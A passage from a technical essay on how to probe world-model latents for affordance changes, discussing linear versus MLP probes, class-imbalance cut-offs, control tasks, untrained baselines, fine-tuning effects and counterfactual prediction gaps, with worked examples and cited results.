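The same problem can arise in the key game. Suppose there are red and blue doors and red and blue keys, as in the decoy-key test, and the agent stands at a door holding one key. "Unlock" is possible if the colours match. If the four combinations are equally common and the latent encodes only the two colours, each along its own direction, logistic regression does no better than guessing. A researcher who stopped there would wrongly report that the latent had lost the information about the key. Fitting separate probes for red and blue doors would correct the mistake.

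Those separate probes would show that the model represents the colour of the key, but not that it has computed whether the door will open. A single linear probe that predicts "possible now" across both door colours would be better evidence, because the probe cannot match the colours itself. Even an untrained network contains accidental combinations of inputs that could account for some of the matching, so the untrained copy is worth probing too.

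### When only the MLP succeeds

If the MLP succeeds and the linear probe fails, the latent contains enough information to predict the label, but some of that success may come from the MLP itself. The world model might store the property in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover. It might store simpler facts, such as the two colours, and leave the probe to combine them. Or the probe might have memorised its training data, which is the concern behind control tasks with random labels. Nanda and colleagues add that labels that seem natural to a researcher, such as "black" versus "white", may not match how the network represents the property.

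Researchers disagree about which probe to prefer. Belinkov's review cites work recommending linear probes because a more complex probe may infer features the network never uses. It also cites the opposite argument, that the most powerful probe gives the best estimate of how much information the latent contains. Both arguments are reasonable because they concern different questions. For affordance changes, I suggest reporting results from both linear and MLP probes, with several MLP sizes, and trying other labels before concluding anything from a gap between the two.

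In the Othello experiments, Li and colleagues split their data at random by position instead of by game, which can inflate a score. This probably made little difference here, since the MLP in the later paper did as well on 1,000 held-out games. Li and colleagues also found that moderately sized MLPs were less accurate on squares that had just changed. An average over all squares hides this, and the steps right after a change are the ones of interest here, so it helps to plot accuracy against the time since the last event.

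Nanda and colleagues also probed for which discs the latest move had flipped. Because most squares do not flip on a given move, they reported the F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged squares that had flipped). A linear probe scored 97.1%.

### How the cut-off hides an event

Plain accuracy would have been a poor choice for the flipped discs, as a worked example shows. Suppose events make up 5% of steps and a probe gives each step a score x. The scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and their mean is 0 for non-events and 1 for events. A random event outscores a random non-event with probability Φ(1/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so the AUROC is 0.76.

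The odds that a step with score x is an event are the odds before seeing the score, 0.05/0.95 or 1 to 19, times the ratio of the two densities at x, which is e^(x − ½). A logistic regression fitted without weights learns these odds. It gives an event a probability above one half only if

x > ½ + ln 19 ≈ 3.44

Events average a score of 1, so very few get that far. The probe catches 0.7% of them.

A positive-class weight c multiplies the learned odds by c, which lowers the cut-off by ln c:

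| Weight c | Cut-off on x | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.44 | 0.7% | 0.03% | 57% | 95% | 0.76 |
| 5 | 1.84 | 20% | 3.3% | 24% | 93% | 0.76 |
| 19 | 0.50 | 69% | 31% | 11% | 69% | 0.76 |

Recall rises nearly a hundredfold from the first row of the table to the last, although every row uses the same representation. The most accurate probe misses almost every event, and always predicting "no event" would match its 95% accuracy.

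Weighting events by c with a cut-off of one half is the same as using no weight and flagging every step whose event probability exceeds 1/(1 + c), which is one in six for c = 5. For the agent that picks up the key on one in five visits, a weight of 5 raises the estimated probability from 0.20 to 0.56, so the probe catches every pickup instead of none. Zhang and colleagues use a weight of 5 for AGWM's event classifier. A recall near zero, which they report for some models, is hard to interpret without knowing the weight and the cut-off.

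*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) reports the same effect in medical data. The task was to predict which of 3,369 women with a tumour near the ovary had cancer, and about 20% did. With a cut-off of 0.5, ordinary logistic regression detected about 30% of the cancers. Rebalancing the training data, or just lowering the cut-off, raised this to 69% to 75%. The AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 in every case.

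Rebalancing makes the probabilities inaccurate. The training data contained 4.2 benign tumours for each malignant one, so balancing them should inflate the log-odds of malignancy by about ln 4.2, or 1.44. The measured inflation was 1.32 to 1.50. Subtracting ln c from a probe's log-odds can undo this, where c is the factor by which rebalancing multiplied the odds of an event in the training data. Balancing the classes by discarding non-events is less attractive, since it often lowered the AUROC as well in simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues.

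### Copying the last affordance vector

Some tests ask for the whole affordance vector at the next step instead of a single yes or no. In Crafter, the vector that Zhang and colleagues use has 38 bits: two for each of 11 milestones and one for each of 16 prerequisite links. Suppose 5% of steps are events and each event flips two bits. A predictor that copies the current vector is then wrong on 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 bits per step, for an accuracy of

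1 − 0.1/38 ≈ 99.7%

Any latent that encodes the current vector lets a probe score 99.7% without predicting any of the events, so that score does not show that the world model predicts anything.

Even when only the event steps are scored, copying gets 36 of the 38 bits right, or 94.7%. It is better to report the share of flipped bits that the probe predicts and the share of unchanged bits that it wrongly flips. Copying scores zero on both. Another useful measure is the share of copying's errors that the probe removes. A probe with 99.9% accuracy across all steps removes about 62% of them, an improvement that looks trivial in the raw percentages.

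### What to report

The AUROC belongs in every report because it does not depend on the cut-off or the event rate, but for the same reason it can make a detector look better than it would be in use. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warn that readers of imbalanced data easily misjudge what a given false-alarm rate means. In the last row of the table above, the detector catches 346 events in 10,000 steps but raises 2,931 false alarms, a false-alarm rate of 31%. A precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the cut-off moves, makes this problem visible. Random guessing gives a precision equal to the event rate, here 5%, so the report should state that rate too.

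It also helps to report recall at a stated false-alarm rate, with the cut-off chosen on validation episodes. The example probe catches 9% of events at a false-alarm rate of 1%, 26% at 5% and 39% at 10%. Comparing two models at the same false-alarm rate prevents one from scoring higher merely because its cut-off is more lenient.

Finally, the number of events limits how precise any of these scores can be. If a probe catches 14 of 20 events, its recall is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%. With 140 of 200, it runs from 63% to 76%. These intervals assume independent events, which is another reason to resample whole episodes. Refitting the probe with new random seeds measures only how stable the fitting is. Li and colleagues did this 100 times and found standard deviations of at most 0.1 percentage points in the error rates, but these don't include the variation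 between samples of games or between separately trained networks.

### Object state changes in V-JEPA 2

Tjitrahardja (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations*, probed a large video model for state changes, such as a change in an object's shape or texture. The model, V-JEPA 2, learns by predicting the representations of hidden parts of a video. The dataset had 5,000 eight-second first-person clips, half of which showed a state change. The training set had 3,000 clips from 90 videos, and the validation set had 2,000 clips from 60 other videos.

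One set of probes used V-JEPA 2's features directly. Another used the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each feature vector using a few entries from a large dictionary (here, at most 32 of 16,384).

| Features | Time resolution | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | averaged over the clip | 0.575 | 0.623 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 32 time bins | 0.654 | 0.702 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 8 time bins | 0.650 | 0.709 |
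| Sparse autoencoder | 32 time bins | 0.682 | 0.751 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall on clips with a change and recall on clips without one. Keeping the order of events clearly helped, as one would expect when detecting a change.

The advantage of the sparse features is harder to interpret. The autoencoder sets most of its values to zero, which is a nonlinear step, so a linear probe on its output is a nonlinear probe of V-JEPA 2. That probe also had 524,288 inputs per clip and only 3,000 training clips, so it could fit almost any labels. The study also used a different fitting routine for each kind of feature. Testing on held-out videos guards against memorisation, but the study used only one split, and clips from the same video are not independent.

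The balanced sample also makes the task look easier than it would be when changes are rare. If the best probe correctly classified 68% of clips with a change and 68% of clips without one, and only 5% of clips contained a change, about one in ten of the clips it flagged would contain one.

Annotators had marked the frame where each change began, and a feature that detected the change itself should peak near that frame. Across all the sparse features, the strongest correlation between peak time and marked time was only 0.15. Several of the features that were more active around the change seemed to respond to a hand moving or pressing on an object, which often accompanies a state change but is not the same thing. V-JEPA 2 was also given the whole clip, including what happened after the change, so these scores measure perception rather than prediction.

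### Failed grasps in ContactGuard

*ContactGuard* (Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi, 2026) instead applies a linear probe to predicted latents. Half a second before a robot closes its gripper, the world model uses recent camera images and the planned actions to predict latents 30 steps ahead, to half a second after closure. A logistic regression then estimates from the last predicted latent whether the grasp will fail. The label is close to an affordance in the sense of Khetarpal and colleagues, since it records whether an action has its intended effect.

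Following the procedure above, the researchers froze the world model, standardised the latents with training data, weighted the two classes equally and chose the cut-off on validation data. They had about 250 labelled grasps for each of four tasks and tested on 50 new grasps per task. When the monitor raised an alarm, the robot paused for five seconds and then continued, so the researchers could see whether the grasp would fail.

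| Task | Failures caught | False alarms | AUROC, predicted latent | AUROC, current latent | AUROC, current latent and planned actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 22 of 25 | 2 of 25 | 0.960 | 0.829 | 0.875 |
| Box | 22 of 22 | 7 of 28 | 0.966 | 0.843 | 0.963 |
| Pencil | 19 of 22 | 3 of 28 | 0.930 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| Towel | 19 of 25 | 1 of 25 | 0.904 | 0.862 | 0.898 |

The chosen cut-offs ranged from 0.022 for the box to 0.613 for the towel, so a default of 0.5 would have given very different results on the box task. The counts are also small, so catching all 22 box failures is compatible with a true recall of about 85%. The differences between the predicted latent and the last column (0.003 for the box and 0.006 for the towel) are too small to mean anything.

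The predicted latent has a clearer lead on the cup and pencil tasks. Zheng and colleagues also tried MLPs on the current latent and planned actions, but these did no better overall than the linear probe on the same inputs. The best MLP scored between 0.798 and 0.943, depending on the task. There were too few labelled grasps for a flexible probe to learn what the actions would lead to. The world model had learned this from unlabelled recordings, and a linear probe could decode the outcome from its prediction. Part of the lead may simply be because the world model received three recent frames and the other probes received only one.

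To check that the monitor responded to the planned actions, the researchers kept the images from successful grasps and substituted actions from failed ones. The estimated probability of failure rose in 64% to 94% of cases, depending on the task.

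## Ruling out other reasons for a probe's success or failure

A probe that scores well on held-out episodes can predict the label from the latent, but the reason may have little to do with what the world model learned about the key. The probe may have learned the rule from its training labels, or the answer may be visible in the current frame. The latent may encode only the time, which happens to correlate with the label. A low score is just as ambiguous, because the problem may be the probe, the data or the choice of latent.

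### When the probe learns the task itself

A large probe with enough labels can learn rules that the world model never learned. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, a language model. They also trained probes on a control task, in which every distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

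| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones, so its small advantage on the real tags may come from memorising. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the usual way to constrain a probe, did not reliably help.

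In the key game, squares can take the place of words, with each square randomly labelled "possible" or "not possible". Every step takes the label of the square where the agent stands. If a probe predicts these labels nearly as well as the real ones, its success on the real ones could come from memorising where the agent tends to be when it has the key. The same squares must appear in the training and test episodes, since otherwise memorised labels would not help in the test. Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and are harder to extend to whole sentences. A label that depends on the whole episode raises the same difficulty, because it is less obvious what to assign the random labels to.

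A different control is to shuffle the labels from step to step, as Zhang did for Breakout. Shuffled labels follow no rule, so no probe can beat guessing on new episodes. A score above guessing therefore means there is a mistake in the code or the train-test split, but a score at guessing does not rule out memorising.

Selectivity also has a weakness. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tried a method without a separate classifier. They trained a prefix of artificial tokens that makes the language model GPT-2 output the tag directly, then compared this method with ordinary probes on both the trained network and a copy with random weights.

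| Method | Trained: real tags | Trained: random tags | Selectivity | Untrained: real tags | Untrained: random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| MLP | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Linear | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 | 38.8% | 35.8% |

The prefix has the lowest selectivity of the three methods on the trained network. On the untrained network, however, it barely beats always guessing the most common tag (12.6%), while the other two learn a good deal from their labels. The two tests disagree because accuracy on random tags depends on the network as well as the probe. Random tags are easy to memorise when the latent clearly identifies the word, and accuracy on them fell for all three methods when the weights were reset.

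For the key, this means a latent that records the agent's square precisely can have lower selectivity than one that records it less precisely, even if both encode the key equally well. So selectivity is safer for choosing between probes on the same latent than for ranking world models.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) rejects the worry that a probe might learn the task itself instead of finding structure in the latent. It argues that if probing is meant to measure how much information a latent contains about a label, there is "no difference" between the two. This reasoning supports the argument, mentioned earlier, for estimating that information with the most powerful probe.

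The same argument limits what such an estimate can show. Processing can lose information but cannot create it, so for a label y, a latent z and the history x of frames and actions from which the network computed z,

I(y; z) ≤ I(y; x)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The history of the key game already settles whether the agent has the key. An untrained network that loses nothing about its input reaches this limit too, so on this measure training could not improve it.

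Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accept the inequality but aim instead to measure how much information a chosen family of probes can extract. An encrypted document, for example, contains as much information about its topic as the plain text does, but someone without the password can use only the plain text. Choosing a linear probe then means hypothesizing that the world model has already combined the frames and actions, leaving only a weighted sum to compute.

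Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose a way to measure how hard it is for a probe to learn the labels. In their setup, a sender has the latents and labels, and a receiver has only the latents. The sender transmits the labels in blocks of growing size. After each block, both fit the same probe to everything sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, so the total is small only if the probe learns from few examples. On ELMo's first layer, an MLP predicted the random tags nearly as accurately as the real ones (91.9% versus 97.5%), but the random tags took 515 kilobits to send, compared with 96 for the real ones.

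For affordance changes, each block should consist of whole episodes, and the probe should need fewer bits than a baseline that uses only the overall rate of changes. If changes occur on 5% of steps, the baseline needs 0.286 bits per step, or about 2,860 bits for 10,000 steps.

### When the input already contains the answer

If the frame shows whether the key is still on the floor, a probe on the raw pixels may predict "possible now" without any world model. Researchers can control for this by fitting the same kind of probe to the raw observations and to the latents of an untrained copy of the network.

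Zhang's results on Breakout show why both the label and the baseline matter. A linear probe on raw pixels recovered the paddle's position and the game score with an R² above 0.99. Probes on IRIS's latents also exceeded 0.99, so their success is no evidence that IRIS learned anything about either. For the ball's horizontal position, the probe on raw pixels had an R² of −1.31. The probe on IRIS's transformer reached the 0.85 reported earlier, but a probe on its image tokenizer alone reached 0.83. The tokenizer processes one frame at a time, so nearly all of the 0.85 comes from perception, and the transformer, which predicts sequences, added 0.02. Zhang acknowledges that probes on single frames may miss what the transformer tracks over time.

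The pixel probe scored −1.31 because it fitted noise in its training data. The ball is visible in the pixels, and even shuffled labels gave a higher score, −0.51. A stronger penalty on large weights would probably have raised both baselines to about 0 or above, so it is fairer to compare IRIS's 0.85 with 0. Each baseline should have its own penalty, chosen on validation episodes.

An untrained recurrent network is a surprisingly strong baseline because its random weights mix every frame and action into the memory, where traces of them remain for a while. *Analyzing analytical methods* (2020) relates this to echo state networks, in which engineers leave a recurrent network random and train only the final readout. *No Training Required* (2019) found that random sentence encoders competed well with trained ones on several probing tasks.

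Hewitt and Liang ran an untrained recurrent network on ELMo's word vectors, and a linear probe on that network got 96.3% of the real tags right. Linear probes on ELMo's two trained layers got 97.2% and 96.6%. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 26.0 and 31.4 for the trained layers, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

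In the key game, an untrained RSSM may similarly retain a trace of "pick up" for several steps, so the comparison should use several random initialisations and several delays after the pickup. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026) applies this kind of baseline to transformers, where training greatly increased the information the state kept about the previous token. A similar gap between trained and untrained RSSMs, growing with the delay, would show that the memory had learned to retain information about the pickup. Resetting only the memory's weights and keeping the trained encoder would show how much of the gap comes from the memory.

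Subtracting the baseline's score from the latent's can mislead if the two contain different information. Suppose the baseline's input is the current frame, which reveals whether the agent has the key in 90% of steps, and the latent contains the answer only for the other 10%. If a probe is right half the time when its input lacks the answer, it scores 95% from the frame alone and 55% from the latent alone. Subtraction gives −40 points, which wrongly suggests that the latent adds nothing. A probe that receives both can reach 100%, so the latent adds the full 5 points missing from the frame's score.

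Conditional probing, the method of Hewitt and colleagues, measures this directly. With B for the baseline and z for the latent, one fits two probes and computes

score of [B, z] − score of [B, 0]

where the zeros fill the latent's place. On the language model RoBERTa, ordinary comparisons had suggested that information about parts of speech fades in later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available in the input layer fades, and the rest persists.

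### When the probe reads the time or the agent's position

Suppose every episode lasts 20 steps and the agent gets the key at a random moment between steps 5 and 15, with each moment equally likely. The chance that it has the key at time t within that range is (t − 5)/10. A probe that can read only the time should guess "key held" after step 10. It will always be right in the first five steps and the last five, and right 75% of the time on average in the ten between:

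(10 × 1 + 10 × 0.75) / 20 = 87.5%

This clock looks even better by AUROC, at 0.96, although the probe has no information about the key. Latents often encode the time. A recurrent memory changes at every step, a transformer usually receives each token's position, and some games display a timer.

One control is to compute the probe's AUROC separately at each step where both labels are common, then average the results. At step 10, the agent has the key in half of the episodes and the clock is the same in all of them, so a probe that reads only the clock gets an AUROC of 0.5. This control needs many episodes, because each contributes only one example per step.

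Another control is to regress time out of the latents before fitting the probe. The simplest version subtracts from each latent the average latent at that step, computed on the training episodes. Regressing on the step number is weaker because it removes only a straight-line trend, and a network may encode time along a curve. The same method can control for the agent's square. This matters because an agent with the key usually heads for the door, so a probe could use the agent's position to predict whether it has the key.

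Such corrections can-introduce errors of their own. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) used probes to test whether a language model had seen benchmark questions during training. The two sets of questions also differed as text, so Braun subtracted a baseline for that difference. Across new random splits, the baseline estimate had a standard deviation 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null distribution used to judge significance. Including this uncertainty raised the one apparently significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. The correction for the key should likewise be re-estimated each time the episodes are resampled.

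Matched pairs avoid most of this estimation because both episodes reach the door at the same time, by the same route and with the same last action. They are the best of these controls when the simulator can produce them.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, had to account for the position of hidden states in a language model's chain of reasoning. They copied single states from the chain into a run in which the model had to answer immediately, then used a linear probe to predict from each state whether the answer would be correct. Earlier states led to correct answers more often, so a probe could do well by detecting a state's position in the chain.

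They trained two kinds of control probe. One had to predict a random label that was the same for every state at a given position. For the other, they shuffled the real labels among the states at each position, which kept the success rate of every position but broke the link to particular questions. The AUROCs, averaged over 25 tasks, were:

| Labels | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
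| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

Position alone evidently explains little of the probes' success. The real probe had a higher AUROC than the within-position control for all 50 combinations of task and model, though in the weakest case it reached only 0.52, which was 0.04 above the control.

Subtracting the control's score works here because position only weakly predicts the label. In the clock example, shuffling the labels within each step would still leave a control AUROC of up to 0.96, so even a perfect probe could have a selectivity of only 0.04. When a correlate is this strong, scoring the probe within each step is more informative.

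### When the network carries information it does not use

A probe may pass all these controls and still find information that the model does not use to make its predictions. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models whose training task required a linguistic property with models whose task did not. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both. Belinkov describes the method as using a control dataset, in which every training example has the same value of the property, so the property cannot help with the task.

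In the key example, one could train a second world model on a version of the game in which doors open whether or not the agent has the key. If a probe detects "key held" just as easily in that model, its success on the original is no evidence that the original model connects the key with the door. This requires a second training run, but it tests the affordance more directly than another probe would.

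In June 2026, an independent researcher examined the question more broadly, using small transformers (0.27 million to 13 million parameters) trained on seven kinds of sequence: Othello games, Bach's music, city routes, aircraft flights, products of permutations, maze paths and web-server logs. The researcher started with the hypothesis that a network encodes a feature if and only if predicting the next token requires that feature.

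The researcher also trained networks on data with tokens shuffled either within each sequence or across the whole corpus. If a probe does almost as well on these networks, it is probably detecting which tokens occur together, not the structure of the sequence. For city routes, the probe's advantage over an untrained network was 0.51 to 0.55 on real data and 0.01 after shuffling across the corpus. But when the researcher copied internal states between sequences, most of the effect was already present in the table of token embeddings. The network may therefore have learned which places occur together without computing a location from the route.

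The researcher published numerical predictions for the mazes and the server logs before training. Finding the next square of a maze path seems to require the current square and the goal, but not the starting square. The researcher therefore predicted that, late in the path, a probe for the starting square would score at most 0.10 higher on the trained network than on an untrained one. The probe scored 0.20 on the trained network and 0.05 on the untrained one, so the prediction failed.

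The researcher then proposed that attention also copies some input tokens forward whether or not they are useful. If so, the size of the first request in a server log should stay decodable, and it did, with a gap of 0.17 over the untrained network. A running count of large responses should not have been decodable, since no single token contains it and the researcher judged it unnecessary for prediction, but its gap was 0.29. Because the count rises during a session, the researcher tested whether the probe relied on position, first by probing only at the fifth position and then by regressing position out. The stricter result was still 0.22, more than twice the limit set in advance.

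The networks were small, and the researcher chose the position controls only after seeing the result. It is also hard to be sure that a feature is useless. Both features could have helped with prediction, since a sensible path does not return to its start, and a visitor who has downloaded many large files may behave differently from one who has not. Even so, the failed predictions are a reason not to infer that a network uses a feature just because a probe can find it. There was a plausible argument that the networks did not need these features, but probes found them anyway.

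Probe scores can also fail to predict how well a model works for planning. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compared LeWorldModel with three variants on Push-T. Linear probes recovered the physical state from all four with an R² of 0.89 or 0.90, but planning success ranged from 49% to 93%.

### When the measurement changes the network

All the probes described so far leave the world model's weights unchanged. Some researchers instead fine-tune the network to output the property of interest, and treat its success as evidence of what it had already learned. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) shows how this inference can fail and proposes PhyIP, a protocol that fits one linear readout to frozen latents and uses it at every time step.

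Their clearest test used a transformer with 109 million parameters, trained to predict orbits. They tried to recover the gravitational force on 50 test sets outside the training range:

| Method | Correlation with true force | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on raw input | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear probe on frozen latents (PhyIP) | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| MLP on frozen latents | 0.88 | 22.5% |
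| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

After full fine-tuning, the network looked as if it had never encoded the force. The fine-tuning data contained stars of only one mass, whereas the original data covered a range of masses. Speed and distance became harder to read from the parts of the network that changed most, but mass did not.

The paper also classifies MLP probes as invasive, but these results do not support that. The MLP did about as well as the linear probe, and no probe can alter frozen latents. The collapse came from changing the model's weights. A large probe may learn too much of the task itself, which is the problem control tasks address.

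Fine-tuning can also make a poor model look good. On simulated supernovae, none of the networks had learned to predict the next state well. A linear readout of the frozen latents missed the total internal energy by 140% on average, and an MLP missed it by 126%. Full fine-tuning cut the error to 18% because the network learned from the new labels what it had not learned before.

Another comparison in the paper is less convincing. In a simulation of turbulent gas, the frozen readout's correlation with the total energy was 0.83, compared with 0.32 for a linear probe on the raw input. But the energy in this simulation is 1.5 times the pressure summed over the grid, and pressure is one of the inputs, so a linear formula on the raw input should predict the energy very closely. The baseline probably did badly because it had a separate weight for every grid cell, while the readout used the same weights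 at each cell and added up the results. A raw-input baseline needs the same design as the probe it is meant to check.

Fitting probes to stored latents, as in the procedure described earlier, avoids this problem. It is still worth checking that the network is in evaluation mode when the latents are computed, because in training mode some layers update running averages during a forward pass even when the weights don't change.

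### What a failed probe shows

A failed probe shows only that this particular probe did not predict the label from this latent on this data. Belinkov quotes early studies that took low accuracy to mean that the network did not represent the property. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider constructed a counterexample by passing the true state of CartPole through an invertible nonlinear function and using the result as the latent. A linear probe did poorly, but an MLP recovered the state perfectly.

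Small samples can also hide an effect. With 20 events and 380 non-events, an AUROC of 0.50 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.37 to 0.63, even if all the steps are independent. Ten times as much data narrows this to about 0.46 to 0.54. A recall of zero is even weaker evidence against an effect, because it may result only from the choice of cut-off.

A null result is more convincing under these conditions:

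- A network trained directly on the frames and actions can predict the label, so the input contains the information.
- Linear and MLP probes both fail at several layers, token positions and delays, with the penalty tuned for each.
- More training episodes do not improve the score.
- The confidence interval, from resampling whole episodes, excludes any effect large enough to matter.
- The same procedure succeeds on a positive control, a label that the latent is known to contain.

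The positive control should be about as hard as the real test. The agent's position is a poor choice because it is visible in every frame and changes constantly. Whether the agent has ever entered a particular room is a closer match. Like having the key, it changes at most once per episode, and the model has to keep it in memory.

If no such label is available, researchers can create an artificial signal by adding a small fixed vector to the latents at every step where the agent has the key. Repeating this with larger vectors shows how strong a signal must be before the probe detects it. This tests whether there is enough data and whether the probe was fitted well, but not whether the probe could detect information that is encoded nonlinearly.

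A more demanding control is to train another copy of the world model with "possible now" as an extra prediction target. If the probe fails on that copy too, even though the copy predicts the label well, the probing procedure is probably at fault. If the probe succeeds on the copy but fails on the original, with the same episodes and the same choice of latent, the original probably doesn't encode the information in a form this probe can read.

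## The counterfactual gap: comparing predictions with and without the change

A probe can find the key in a latent even if the world model would predict the same future without it. The counterfactual gap avoids this problem because it compares the model's own predictions, and it needs no labels. From one latent z, the world model g predicts what follows the action a that causes the event, then what follows some other action a′. The gap is the distance between the two predictions:

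gap = ‖g(z, a) − g(z, a′)‖

If the agent stands at the key, a is "pick up" and a′ could be "wait". Zhang and colleagues report gaps of 0.08 for a plain RSSM and 1.64 for AGWM in KeyDungeon, but these numbers mean little unless we know how large the gap should be.

### Ways to compute the gap

One can measure the distance between the predicted latents, or decode both and compare the images. Both rollouts can also continue for several steps with the same later actions, which matters for the key because picking it up has no effect on the door until the agent gets there. Another variant keeps the action fixed and changes the condition, for example by predicting the result of "unlock" from both latents of a matched pair.

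The comparison action should do nothing in the game. An all-zero action vector may still do something, because zero represents the average action if the training code subtracts the mean from every action.

*ActSWM* (Gan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measures a variant of this gap using recorded Minecraft play. Models were given 32 steps of video and then produced two rollouts, one with the player's recorded actions and one with no keys pressed. The gap is the first rollout's cosine similarity to the recorded future minus the second's. At the end of the rollout, a version of LeWorldModel scored 0.972 with the recorded actions and 0.970 without them, a gap of 0.002. The ActSWM model scored 0.923 and 0.163, a gap of 0.760.

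ActSWM also planned better. Its reported gains imply that it mined stone in 19 of 20 trials, compared with 10 for LeWorldModel. But its training loss pushes the two rollouts apart whenever their similarity exceeds 0.7, even if the player is walking against a wall and would end up in the same place without pressing the key. The recordings don't show what would have happened if the player had done nothing, so we can't use them to check whether 0.760 is too large.

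In models that sample, such as DreamerV3, chance differences between the two rollouts add to the gap. *Twin Rollouts* (Ma, Shi and Xu, 2026) proposes giving both rollouts the same random numbers at each time step, so that only the actions differ. It also proposes running the simulator with each set of actions to find which pixels should change, and counting any other difference as an error, such as a wall that moves when the agent picks up a key. This check is useless when the action moves a first-person camera, since every pixel may then change. The paper illustrates the idea in a small gridworld but does not test it on a large model.

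### Why raw distances are not comparable across models

Suppose a programmer multiplies every latent of a model by 10 and divides the weights applied to them by 10. The model's decoded predictions stay the same, but its latent gap becomes 10 times larger.

In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) reversed the actions given to several models on Push-T and measured how much the squared prediction error rose. It rose by 0.3834 for LeWorldModel and by 0.00364 for DINO-WM, a model that predicts the features of a pretrained image encoder. Both models clearly used the action, but the hundredfold difference doesn't show that LeWorldModel used it more, because each model's error is in the units of its own latent space.

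Dividing the gap by the typical distance between a model's latents removes the overall scale, but models can still weight the same facts differently. One may use most of its coordinates for the agent's position and another for the objects in the room. Decoded images have common units, but they weight each fact by the number of pixels it occupies. A move changes the square that the agent leaves and the one it enters, while a pickup may change only one square. An ordinary step can therefore produce a larger gap than the pickup that makes the door openable.

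### The same gap from a correct model and a wrong one

Even with perfect units, a large gap does not show that the model has learned the precondition. Put the agent at the locked door, with or without the key, and let it choose "unlock" or "wait". Write 1 if the model predicts an open door and 0 if it predicts a closed one:

| | Correct model | Model in which "unlock" always works | Model that ignores the action |
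|---|---|---|---|
| Key, "unlock" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Key, "wait" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No key, "unlock" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No key, "wait" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gap with the key | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gap without the key | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference between the gaps | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With the key in hand, the gap is 1 for both the correct model and the model in which "unlock" always works. The difference between the gaps with and without the key is 1 for the correct model and 0 for the other. This comparison is an argument about what the gap can establish, not a published metric. The same reasoning applies beyond doors, so any test of an affordance change needs a case where the action should fail.

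It is best to report all four predictions, because a difference of 0 has several possible causes. Distances also lose the sign. A model that opens the door on "wait" and keeps it closed on "unlock" would have a gap of 1 with the key. To keep the sign, one can let P be the probability that the predicted frame shows an open door and compute

[P(key, unlock) − P(key, wait)] − [P(no key, unlock) − P(no key, wait)]

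The two starting latents can come from a matched pair, which tests whether the model's predictions account for a key the agent already has. Starting all four rollouts from a single latent from before the pickup tests whether the model predicts the change itself. In each rollout, the agent does "pick up" or "wait", walks to the door by the same route, and then does "unlock" or "wait". Only "pick up" followed by "unlock" should open the door.

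Expert recordings rarely show an action failing, so they favour the model in which "unlock" always works. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a likely example from robotics. A video model showed a robot lifting a milk carton, although the real lift had failed and the instruction called for a failure. *MiraBench* attributes this to training data that mostly showed successes. Also, if the expert always does the same thing in a given situation, a model can predict the outcome without using the action. *AnyGoal* (2026) replaced the recorded actions with others and found that predictions changed less in regions where the expert's goal left few choices of action.

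### Checking the gap against a copied simulator

A gap of zero is correct if the action makes no difference, so the natural standard for the gap is the difference the action would make in the real environment. Researchers can measure this difference by forking a simulator, which means saving its complete state and continuing from two copies with different actions.

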